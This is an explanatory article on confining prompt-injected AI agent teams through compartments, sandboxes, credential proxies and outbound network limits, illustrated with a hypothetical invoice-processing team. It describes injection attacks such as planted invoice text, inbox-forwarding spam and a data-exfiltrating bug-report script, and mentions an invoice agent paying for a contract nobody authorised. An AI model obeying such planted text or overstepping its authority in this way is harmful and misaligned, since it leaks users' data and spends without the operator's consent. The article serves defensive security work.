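# Containing a hijacked AI agent: sealed agent teams and outbound network limits

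## Prompt injection, worker agents and the idea of limited damage

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command shell, a database or an email account. A program called a harness runs the model in a loop. The harness sends the model a text containing its instructions and task, and the model replies with text that may include a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. Companies now run such agents in teams. An agent called the orchestrator splits a job into tasks, assigns them to worker agents and combines the results. Each worker carries out one task with its own tools.

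Prompt injection is an attack on this loop. Someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, such as an email, web page or database record, and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. An injected worker is one that is following planted instructions.

Developers have had some success in making injection rarer. Confinement is a separate effort, which they pursue because they expect some attempts to get through. Its main tools are the compartment (a group of agents, data and credentials with enforced limits on what enters and leaves), the sandbox (an execution environment that restricts the files, processes and network a program can reach) and control over egress (the network traffic that leaves a sandbox or compartment).

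### Why models mix up instructions and data

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traces the vulnerability to prompt injection to how a model receives its input. Everything arrives as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email all sit in that sequence, and nothing in the model enforces the authority of one part over another. Developers do label the parts and train models to favour some of them. Anthropic's engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* says that such measures shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it can do.

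Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed values separately, so the database never executes the values. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data, and much of their usefulness comes from acting on ordinary prose. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids. A jailbreak may do little more than embarrass the vendor, but in a prompt injection the attacker is usually a third party, and the user loses data or money.

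In June 2025, Willison listed many products with this weakness, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab's Duo chatbot in the preceding weeks. He notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of these cases, usually by closing the route through which stolen data could leave. The typical fix therefore changed what an injected agent could reach and did not depend on the model ignoring the planted text.

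Models have become harder to hijack. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since replaced, succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on single attempts in a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt between them, the figure rose to between 5 and 6 per cent. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, cites a test in which humans achieved a 100 per cent bypass rate against twelve proposed defences. The two results are not directly comparable because the systems and attackers differ, but in both cases a patient attacker could still succeed.

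How often attackers try is less clear. McKerchar describes the best-known cases as research demonstrations and says that no widely understood catastrophe at the scale of a large company had yet occurred. He also reports a Google study of public web pages, published in April 2026, which found that malicious injection attempts rose 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. He does not give the starting number, and the figure counts all attempts, whether or not an agent obeyed them.

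### Likelihood and damage

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says better training and filtering have made failures less likely, but the potential damage has grown because companies give more capable agents more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year before the article appeared.

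The damage an attacker could do through a hijacked agent is usually called the blast radius. It is the set of permissions the attacker gains by taking over the agent, or everything the agent can read, change or send, directly or through other agents. In a team, for example, a worker that cannot send email may still be able to write text that a second worker will send.

Different measures reduce the chance that an injection succeeds and the damage it does. If a firm's agents face a thousand injection attempts, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the firm should expect about one to succeed. A filter that halves that chance halves the expected number of successes, but an attacker who gets through gains as much as before. Removing a permission leaves the chance of success unchanged but reduces the loss from each successful attack. Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent with read-only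 access to a database far more broadly than one that writes to a live system.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security chiefs, breaks potential damage down further into three parts. An agent's reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations open to it. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible once controls are in force. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious thing it can finish before an independent person or system has to decide. The guide gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read sensitive records, and the approval does not close other routes by which those records could leave.

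### An invoice team

For example, a firm uses an orchestrator and four workers to process its suppliers' invoices. Each worker has two permissions.

| Worker | Reading permission | Acting permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read emailed invoices | Fill in a form |
| Ledger | Read supplier records | Draft payments |
| Researcher | Fetch web pages | Write notes |
| Mailer | Read approved drafts | Send email |

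A human approves every payment. The orchestrator assigns the tasks and passes results from one worker to the next.

Outsiders can put text directly in front of two of these workers, Reader and Researcher. Anyone with the firm's address can email an invoice to Reader, and anyone can publish a page that Researcher might fetch. Ledger and Mailer work only from the firm's own records and drafts, but some of that material originally came from outsiders, because the form that Reader fills in contains whatever Reader took from the invoice.

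The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by the boundary where separation first breaks down. The five boundaries are those between an agent and its user, its tools, the actions it executes, other agents, and the wider environment. An injected invoice breaks the boundary between Reader and its tools, because Reader treats content returned by a tool as an instruction. If Reader's output then steers Ledger, the boundary between agents has also failed. Jing and colleagues write that in a well-isolated system, a message from one agent has limited influence and cannot direct the other agents without being verified.

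Splitting work among agents can therefore help or hurt. Anthropic notes that a subordinate agent can read untrusted content and return structured facts instead of raw text, which is roughly Reader's job. But if the other agents trust Reader's form more than they would trust the original email, because the form came from a teammate, the attacker gains influence over them by going through Reader.

### Older ideas about confinement

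The problem of running a program without trusting it is more than fifty years old. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that somebody else wrote. The customer wants the result back but wants none of the data to reach the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem and listed ways the data could escape. The service might write a file where its owner can find it, send a message to another process, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also vary the load it puts on the machine, so that another program could read the signal by measuring how fast the system runs. He sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information.

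Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program cannot call any other program. This would work, but he judged it quite impractical. He offered a weaker rule, transitivity, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. For the invoice team, this means that confining Reader achieves little if Reader can pass data to an unconfined worker. Lampson also calculated that restricting the format of the bill could cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. A form with fixed fields for the amount, date and invoice number limits Reader in much the same way, but adding a free-text "comments" field would remove much of that protection.

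Lampson was worried about data going out. In a prompt injection attack, hostile text has to come in first, and his rules do not address that inbound flow.

Two years later, in 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for secure systems. The most often cited is least privilege, which says that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. They wrote that its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, which is the same argument now made about blast radius. Another principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check the authority for every access to every object, and they recognized that this depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Agents make this harder because the system can establish that a request came from Ledger, but not whether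 it originated with the firm or with text in an invoice.

Three of the other principles reappear in agent security. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to refuse access by default and grant it only with permission. An allowlist applies this to a network by listing the permitted destinations and refusing all others. They also favoured locks that need two keys held by different parties, and the human who approves Ledger's drafts acts as a second key. Finally, they warned that every mechanism shared between users could carry information between them. The equivalent in an agent team is a bridge, which is any component (such as the orchestrator), person or data store through which information crosses between compartments.

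### Zero trust, and where the analogy stops

For a long time, companies protected their networks mainly at the edge, so an employee who had logged in, or an intruder who had broken in, could move around inside with little to stop them. Zero trust designs instead check every request and give no extra trust to those from inside the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the reference document from the US standards agency NIST, compares the old model to an airport, where everyone in the boarding area is trusted because they have passed the security checkpoint. Zero trust shrinks the boarding area by moving the checkpoint closer to each resource. The system grants access for one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs, and access to one resource doesn't automatically give access to another.

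Microsegmentation builds this into a network by dividing it into small zones, each with its own rules on who may connect. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, assumes that breaches will occur and advises designers to minimise the harm. Older segmentation relied on address ranges and fixed rules, while microsegmentation can also consider attributes of each request and keep checking while a connection is open. CISA presents it as an addition to existing defences, not a replacement. The invoice firm could put its supplier records in a zone that accepts connections only from Ledger. An injected Researcher then could not connect to the database, whatever instructions it had read on a web page.

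This applies well to agents, up to a point. Zero trust works best against an intruder with the wrong identity or in the wrong place, but an injected worker has the right identity and is where it should be. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "hijacked authorized agent". The paper studies scientific computing clusters, where an agent inherits the file permissions and login tickets of the researcher who launched it. Authentication succeeds because the credentials are valid, and authorisation succeeds because the researcher is allowed to open those files. Existing tools, in the paper's words, check "identity, but not intent". Clusters are unusually open and share a lot of storage, so the exposure is probably wider there than in a firm that has already divided its permissions, but the same problem exists in both.

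Rose and colleagues warned in a 2020 NIST report that an attacker with valid credentials can still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach, and that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task the attacker isn't authorized to perform. Zero trust does guarantee that a hijacked account can't exceed its own permissions. The possible damage therefore depends mainly on how broad those permissions are, which is why writers on agent security keep returning to least privilege when they discuss identity.

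An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody attacks it. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit. An employee would recognise a new contract and ask somebody, and conventional software would stop because its rules do not cover the case. The agent may pay, and every component would permit the payment even though no one has authorised the firm to enter the contract.

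Detection after the event has the same problem. Anthropic observes that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows a successful, authorised call. Lampson noted in 1973 that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the victim with no sign that anything happened. Li and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour with limits derived from its task, such as which files it should open and how much data it should send. In their tests, those limits alone caught 75 per cent of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised the figure to 100 per cent for attacks that leave a recognisable trace.

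### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

If identity cannot expose a hijacked agent, a designer can instead consider which combinations of abilities make an agent worth hijacking. Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's private data and send it out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of theft.

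Willison points out that the third ability includes any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click, since each of these can pass information to an outside server. A single tool can also supply the entire trifecta. He cites a GitHub connector that could read both private code repositories and public issues, which anybody may file, and could create public proposals containing what it found in the private repositories. He criticises products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security, and he advises users who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta.

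Meta turned this into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three properties must not run autonomously and requires a person's approval or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it includes changing things as well as sending them. The rule therefore covers an agent that deletes records on a stranger's orders, even though it leaks nothing.

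Meta gives the example of an assistant that handles a user's email and receives a spam message with instructions to gather the contents of the inbox and forward them. The designer can remove A, untrusted input, by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, so the planted text never reaches it. Removing B, access to sensitive data, leaves the assistant with nothing sensitive to steal. Removing C, unrestricted communication, means the assistant can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each restriction makes the assistant less useful, especially the loss of inbox access. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. It might begin on the open web with no private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

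The rule is attractive because it does not depend on recognising an attack. Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it, that the rule does not cover lesser harms such as false information in an agent's answer, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it. McKerchar adds that the agents people most want fall within the trifecta because their usefulness depends on reading people's data, following outside events and taking action.

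Judged by its direct inputs, each worker on the invoice team passes the rule. Reader handles untrusted invoices and some private data, but it cannot send anything. Researcher handles untrusted pages and makes outside requests, but it holds no private records. Ledger and Mailer have sensitive data and the power to act, but they don't read strangers' text directly. The team as a whole, however, has all three properties, and the orchestrator moves text between its members. Meta framed the rule for one agent in one session, so the result for a team depends largely on whether Reader's form still counts as untrustworthy input when it reaches Ledger. If it does, Ledger has all three properties and fails the rule.

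Security engineers disagree about where to draw the boundary in a team like this. Supporters of sealed teams would divide agents into compartments by function and by how sensitive their data is, with few, narrow channels between them. Others would block every outbound network connection that the task does not need. A third group would attach the rules to the data itself, so that a payment draft built from a stranger's invoice keeps its restrictions wherever it goes. Those who worry most about lost usefulness prefer lighter limits, with people and monitoring software supervising the agents and quarantining any that misbehave.

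## The case for sealed teams divided by data sensitivity and function

Supporters of sealed teams assume that an attacker will eventually hijack one of the workers, so they arrange the team so that the attacker gains little from hijacking any one of them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) takes this assumption furthest. In its framework for agents that manage computer infrastructure, an attacker whose injection succeeds is assumed to control every later tool call, so each safeguard has to work without relying on the model.

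*Build a multi-agent supervisor pattern on Red Hat AI* (2026) gives an example in which an online shop's checkout fails and an agent has to find the cause. The agent needs performance metrics, application logs and notes on past incidents, so it holds credentials for three systems, and one malicious log entry could give an attacker access to all three. Under the supervisor pattern, an orchestrator hands the investigation to three workers, each with access to only one system. An attacker who hijacks the log worker can search the logs but can't connect to the metrics or the incident notes.

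Splitting the job does not achieve this by itself. Three agents in one container share memory and network rules, and each can use any credentials the previous one left behind. Red Hat creates a sandbox for each worker, opens only the connections that worker needs, and deletes the sandbox when the worker finishes. The company ran the whole sequence on a real computing cluster with simulated data. The sandbox blocked a connection outside its rules, but Red Hat does not report trying an injection.

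Permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous together, as with the lethal trifecta, so OpenAI advises companies to test an agent's capabilities in combination.

### Where the two divisions differ

A firm can divide its workers into compartments by function or by data sensitivity. Division by function gives each job its own compartment, so one worker reads invoices and another drafts payments. Division by data sensitivity sorts the firm's material into classes, such as public, internal and confidential, and gives each class a compartment with all the workers it needs. Both methods produce the same compartments in Red Hat's example, because each job uses one system and each system holds one kind of data, but they produce different compartments for the invoice team.

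| Material | Compartment by function | Compartment by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed invoices, with bank details | Reader | Confidential |
| Supplier records and payment drafts | Ledger | Confidential |
| Web pages and research notes | Researcher | Public |
| Acknowledgements to suppliers | Mailer | Internal |
| Payment notices, with bank details | Mailer | Confidential |

Reader and Ledger both handle bank details, so a firm that sorts agents by data sensitivity would put them in the same compartment, which keeps the details away from Researcher and the open web. But Reader also takes in text from strangers, and an injected Reader would share a compartment with Ledger, which has the supplier records and the authority to draft payments. If the two agents share storage or credentials, the attacker can draft a payment directly, and the human approver is the only remaining safeguard.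 Dividing agents by function as well puts Reader and Ledger in separate compartments.

Mailer has the opposite problem. Its single function covers both routine acknowledgements and payment notices, so an injection in a routine reply could expose the bank details of every supplier with a pending notice. A firm that divides its workers by data sensitivity would run two mail workers, and the one that writes acknowledgements would never receive bank details.

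Dividing teams by sensitivity mainly limits what can leak, while dividing them by function mainly limits what a hijacked worker can change. Neither stops false information that travels along an approved route. Reader's form is supposed to carry an account number from the invoice to Ledger, so if an attacker puts a false number on the invoice, it reaches Ledger under either arrangement. Ledger has to catch it by comparing the number with the supplier's record.

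Published guidance draws on both data sensitivity and function. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, a control written for banks by an open-source foundation for the finance industry, calls for classifying agents by data sensitivity, privilege and risk, and for separating duties across a workflow. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, puts more weight on function. It recommends defined roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" (the agent that carries out changes). If the invoice firm combined the two approaches, it would keep its four functions and split Mailer in two.

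### What containers, gVisor and virtual machines separate

Each compartment needs an enforced boundary, usually a sandbox around each worker. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the operating system they share with everything else on the machine. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs must send it requests, called system calls, to open files, start other programs or use the network.

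An ordinary container gives a program its own view of files and running processes, but all containers on a machine share one kernel. Podala Narasimha notes that a single kernel flaw is enough for hostile code to escape. gVisor, a sandbox from Google, handles the container's system calls with a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program, which leaves much less of the real kernel open to attack. A full virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the host computer.

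In its account of May 2026, Anthropic describes three isolation patterns for its own products. None of them relies on an ordinary container alone.

| Sandbox | What the agent's code gets to itself | What it still shares | Anthropic product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Files and process list | The host's kernel | None of the three |
| Operating-system sandbox | Rules on what it may write and connect to | The user's kernel and readable files | Claude Code |
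| gVisor container | Files, processes and a substitute kernel | The host's kernel, through a narrower opening | Code execution in claude.ai |
| Full virtual machine | Files, processes and a complete kernel | The hypervisor and any folders the user connects | Claude Cowork |

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a container whose files last for one session. The code can't touch the user's computer, so the container mostly protects Anthropic's infrastructure and keeps customers separate from one another. The lack of a lasting workspace also limits what Claude can do.

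Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the developer's own machine. Its sandbox lets it read files and write inside the project folder, and blocks network access by default. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply these limits to each command. Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command without the limits.

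Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge whether a shell command is safe, so the company confines the code that the agent writes to a virtual machine. The machine can see only the folders that the user has connected, and an administrator can limit which folders those may be. Users can also make a folder read-only, or allow changes but no deletions. In the first version the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside component had the authority to grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out, because any startup failure in the machine made the product unusable. It says the move had minimal effect on security, since the agent's code still runs inside the machine, which controls what that code can reach. Locally installed tool servers, which connect the agent to other software, also run outside, and administrators decide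 which to allow.

All three patterns protect a user or a company from an agent. To protect agents from one another, a firm has to run each worker in its own sandbox, as Red Hat does, but not every sandbox has to be the strongest kind. Podala Narasimha reserves kernel-level isolation mainly for workers that run code they wrote themselves. On the invoice team, Reader only fills in a form and has little use for a shell, so removing its shell may protect the team more than strengthening its sandbox. Researcher would need the stronger sandbox if it ran scripts to process what it found on the web.

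Anthropic's experience also supports using standard components. The hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters it used held up, but a network proxy the company had built itself failed in its most consequential incident.

### Separate memory and narrow hand-offs

A sandbox confines the programs a worker runs, but not the text the worker reads and passes on. Tool results normally stay in an agent's context (the text the harness sends to the model), so the model rereads an injected instruction before every later decision.

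Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, measured the effect on an undefended agent. In tasks that took four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time when the planted text arrived with the first call, 15.4 per cent when it arrived with the second, and 5.9 per cent with the third. Their system, AgentSys, keeps tool results out of the main agent's memory altogether. For the invoice team, with the orchestrator as the main agent, it would work like this:

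1. Before anyone opens the invoice, the orchestrator lists the fields it wants back and the type of each one, such as a number for the amount and text for the supplier's name.
2. The system fetches the invoice and starts a short-lived worker to read it. The worker receives the invoice, the list of fields and a record of earlier tool calls. It does not receive the user's request or the orchestrator's memory.
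3. The worker returns the fields as structured data. Ordinary software checks the format, and the system then discards the worker's context along with the original text.
4. If the worker wants to use another tool that changes or sends something, a second model decides whether that call fits the user's request. This validator never sees the invoice, so text in the invoice can't address it directly.
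5. If the validator refuses, another model deletes anything in the invoice that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Because the orchestrator chooses the fields before the invoice arrives, a hostile invoice can't persuade it to accept more. Wen and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 injection tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These results are for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

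| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| Validator and text-cleaning only | 8.62% | 62.49% |
| Separate memory only | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% |

Separate memory prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, without any model having to detect them. This is the strongest experimental support for placing the boundary there. On a second benchmark, attacks against the full system succeeded 4.25 per cent of the time. When an attacking model refined its prompts over repeated attempts on AgentDojo, the success rate rose from 0.78 to 2.06 per cent overall and reached 6.94 per cent in the banking tasks, which most resemble invoice work.

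AgentSys improved security less with the newer GPT-5.1 than with the older model, and it reduced useful work more. Without any defence, only 3.79 per cent of attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded, and AgentSys cut that to 0.28 per cent. But the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that share fell by only about two points.

The hand-off is the remaining weak point. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can carry an instruction, so an attacker could put one in place of the supplier's name. Their software check is also looser than the word "typed" suggests, because it confirms that the worker returned valid structured data but does not enforce the list of fields. One of their test attacks tried to make the worker add an extra field. The invoice firm could be stricter, because invoices are predictable. A few lines of ordinary code can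 reject an unexpected field or an amount that isn't a number, and replace the supplier's name with a reference number from the firm's own records.

Red Hat's hand-offs are less restricted, since each worker returns a written summary that the orchestrator uses to decide what to do next. Red Hat says the damage from a hijacked log worker stops at that worker's sandbox. This is true of its credentials and network access, but the worker can still write a false summary or put instructions in it. Podala Narasimha's design adds a check after the hand-off. If a hostile log entry persuades one agent to recommend shutting down a live service, and a second agent agrees, a fixed rule at the tool gateway blocks the command. If the gateway fails, the infrastructure's own controls block it. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, and acknowledges that a hijacked agent could still write misleading summaries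 or propose subtly harmful changes.

Hand-offs can also leak data in the other direction. Red Hat's orchestrator runs in Anthropic's cloud while the workers run on the company's own machines, so any customer name in a task description ends up outside the company. Red Hat recommends describing tasks in general terms, such as asking for all errors within a time window, and letting the worker fill in the specifics.

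Separate memory also has to stay separate over time. Red Hat deletes everything when a worker finishes. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that stops a worker after five idle minutes but keeps its disk and reconnects it when the next message arrives. This lets an agent resume a long job, but planted text saved to the disk can also survive the restart. Anthropic warns that an agent may reload such text every time it starts.

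### Identities, secrets and connections

A system can enforce different limits on different agents only if it can tell them apart. The six agencies therefore recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificate, keeping a register of approved agents, and refusing any agent or key not on the register. If Ledger and Mailer shared one account, the supplier database could not accept one and refuse the other, and investigators could not tell afterwards which had acted.

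OpenAI adds that an agent should have a separate identity from the employee it works for, and that its authority should come from the task. When somebody assigns a job, the system issues a token that records the requester and the permitted purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and one kind of action. Podala Narasimha proposes that each tool check both the requester's and the agent's permissions, and allow only what both may do. This guards against the "confused deputy" problem, in which somebody manipulates a program that has more authority than they do. Without this check, a junior clerk who isn't allowed to see bank details could get them by asking Ledger.

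Mutual authentication applies these identities to every connection by requiring both sides to present certificates before any data passes. When a person visits a website, normally only the site proves who it is. Agyn, a platform built by Benkovich and Valkov, issues each agent a certificate when the agent starts and deletes the certificate when the agent stops. Its gateway passes the verified identity to every service behind it. Benkovich and Valkov describe the design but do not test it against attacks. On the invoice team, mutual authentication would stop an injected Researcher from posing as Ledger but, like other identity checks, would not stop an injected Reader from sending Ledger a false form.

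An attacker who copies a password or API key (a code that lets software use an online service) can use it from anywhere, so these secrets should be kept away from the agent. A credential proxy does this. To send a message, Mailer passes a request to the proxy without a key. The proxy checks the request against its rules, adds the key, forwards the request to the email service and returns the reply. Agyn achieves much the same by placing each secret in a separate container with the tool that needs it. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets a limited, single-session token that Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own login.

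An attacker who hijacks Mailer can still send requests through the proxy, so the proxy needs limits, such as caps on the number and size of messages Mailer may send. But the attacker can't steal the key and loses access when the firm shuts Mailer down. OpenAI cautions, however, that shutting down an agent doesn't by itself revoke its authority. A token that another service already holds may keep working until it expires or somebody cancels it.

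### A fleet of nine healthcare agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a company applying these ideas. It describes nine agents that a healthcare technology company ran using Claude and the open-source agent framework OpenClaw. Maiti is vice-president of trust at the health technology company Commure and founded and runs nFactor Technologies, which sells security services, so Maiti has a commercial interest in the approach.

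The fleet shows how credentials accumulate when nobody designs compartments. One agent's shell start-up file, which runs whenever a command session opens, contained 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's AI service. Any process on the same machine could read the file that held all of the agent's stored credentials. An attacker who hijacked that agent could have collected the keys and used them elsewhere long after the company fixed the agent.

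Maiti's architecture has four layers. gVisor containers isolate each agent's code from the host and from the other agents. A credential proxy beside each agent holds that agent's keys. Network rules give each type of agent its own allowlist, so research agents and operations agents can reach different services. In the fourth layer, the framework attaches a trusted label to each incoming message, recording the sender, channel and time, and marks quoted messages and tool results as untrusted. Maiti calls this layer the most brittle because it is the only one that depends on the model, which must follow instructions about what to trust.

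Maiti presents the work as a 90-day hardening programme, though the dated stages cover about five weeks. The company began on 3 February 2026 with machines that had no firewall. On 16 February it introduced a version with a firewall, tighter file permissions and automatic security updates. A third version, on 9 March, added logging of outbound connections and filtering of the internet addresses that agents could look up. By then all the agents had rules in their instructions about untrusted text, but the company had not yet added gVisor, the credential proxies or the network allowlists for each agent. Maiti describes the complete four-layer design as the current migration target.

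This limits what the reported results can show. An audit on 11 March found four serious problems, including the 12 keys, and the company fixed all four the same day by deleting keys and correcting file permissions. Six of the nine machines had no finding above low severity. These are real improvements in housekeeping, but they came before the compartments were complete. There was no control group, and Maiti does not report attacking the fleet before and after the changes. The timing does support the case for credential proxies, which keep keys away from agents so that agents can't leave them in the wrong file. The audit found keys in the shell file two days after the third hardened version appeared, which suggests that rules about where to store keys are hard to maintain even across nine machines.

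Maiti also compares the architecture with eleven cases that Shapira and colleagues recorded when they tested OpenClaw agents, and counts nine as directly covered. That count is generous because it includes a case in which the agents helped each other solve a problem and nothing needed preventing, which leaves eight. Maiti also did not rerun the attacks, but reasoned about which layer ought to stop each one. The company used another AI agent for the audit, and that agent needed access to every machine, which creates a separate problem.

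### What FINOS, MITRE and governments ask for

FINOS covers most of the steps above and is the most specific about storage. It recommends separate containers for each type of agent, and virtual machines where security needs are high. Each type should have its own credentials, encryption key, temporary files, and database or section of one. FINOS also recommends that firms write down which types of agent may communicate with each other, filter the messages by data type and format, and regularly hire testers to attack the boundaries between agents. It acknowledges that using these controls can slow the agents down and makes the system harder to run. It offers no measurements of how well the controls work.

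MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Its segmentation entry, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Segmentation of AI Agent Components*, recommends boundaries around an agent's tools and data sources, limits on how often the agent may use a tool, and a sandbox built from a clean copy before each run. It does not cover how to divide a team. A companion entry, in PromptRiskDB's *Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components*, recommends a common data format and checks on what passes in and out of tools and data sources, which supports typed hand-offs.

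The six agencies also recommend that delegated permissions expire, that agents be unable to change their own privileges or write to the logs that record their actions, and that high-risk agents run in separate domains. They suggest requiring several agents to agree on decisions of moderate importance, and requiring a human to agree as well on important ones. Agreement among agents provides less protection if they have all read the same poisoned document.

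The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. On a plain reading, that rules out an invoice team that handles bank details and drafts payments, however well the firm seals it. Advocates of compartments generally hope to make such uses acceptable. The agencies recommend the same methods but don't share the advocates' confidence that they are enough.

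NIST, the US standards agency, has offered less guidance so far. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the government's main catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Multi-agent systems are one of the project's five proposed uses, but by early December 2026 its website had an outline for predictive AI and no draft for multi-agent systems.

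### More agents, more channels

The obvious objection is that splitting one agent into several gives defenders more to defend. The six agencies themselves warn that every component of an agent system widens the attack surface, and that a fault in one can spread to others. Each new worker needs an identity, a set of rules and a way to receive tasks and return results, and any of these can be wrong. The number of possible channels also grows faster than the number of agents, since a team of n agents has n(n − 1) possible one-way channels. The invoice firm's orchestrator and four workers have 20, and splitting Mailer in two raises that to 30.

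A firm doesn't have to open every possible channel. If workers may communicate only with the orchestrator, each needs one channel in and one channel out, for a total of 8 in the original team and 10 after the split. The drawback is that everything then passes through the orchestrator.

Supporters also point out that a single agent already has these channels inside its context. When one agent reads an invoice and drafts the payment, every word of the invoice can influence the draft, and ordinary software cannot inspect what passes from one step to the other. Splitting the agent turns that hidden influence into a message that the firm can restrict, check and log. The AgentSys results support this for one arrangement, in which separate memory alone stopped most attacks. But those tests covered only attacks that arrive through tool results, not mistakes in the certificates, proxies and network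 rules that a real deployment also needs.

The reply works only if each hand-off carries less than the shared context it replaces. If Reader forwards the full text of each email to Ledger, the attacker's text still reaches the agent that drafts payments, and the firm has another component to maintain. Some tasks are also not worth splitting. Red Hat considers a single sandbox sufficient when an agent needs only one system, and recommends dividing the work when a hijacked agent could reach more than one. By that test, the invoice firm gains from keeping Reader apart from Ledger. It would gain little from having one worker look up a supplier's record and another copy the details into a draft, since both would need the same confidential data and the second would act on whatever the first reported.

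## The case for restricting outbound network access

However well a firm seals its team, some traffic has to cross the boundary. Mailer sends email, Researcher fetches web pages, and every worker may exchange text with a model on another company's servers. Supporters of egress control focus on this traffic. They argue that stolen data does little harm if it cannot leave, so a firm should block every outbound connection the task does not need. An attacker who hijacks Ledger can then read the supplier records but has nowhere to send them.

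OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an attack that restricting outbound access prevents. An attacker files a bug report and asks Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to run a short script that supposedly reproduces the fault. The script sends details of the latest code change to the attacker's server. With internet access off, Codex may still run the script, but the details don't reach the server.

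In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory for agents that run code. The first restricts outbound network access, and the other two stop the agent from writing files outside its working folder and from changing its own configuration. Besides preventing data theft, restricting outbound access stops a hijacked agent from opening a remote shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands into the machine. The team wants the operating system to enforce the restriction because an application can inspect a command before it starts but can't track other programs the command launches, and attackers often use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one.

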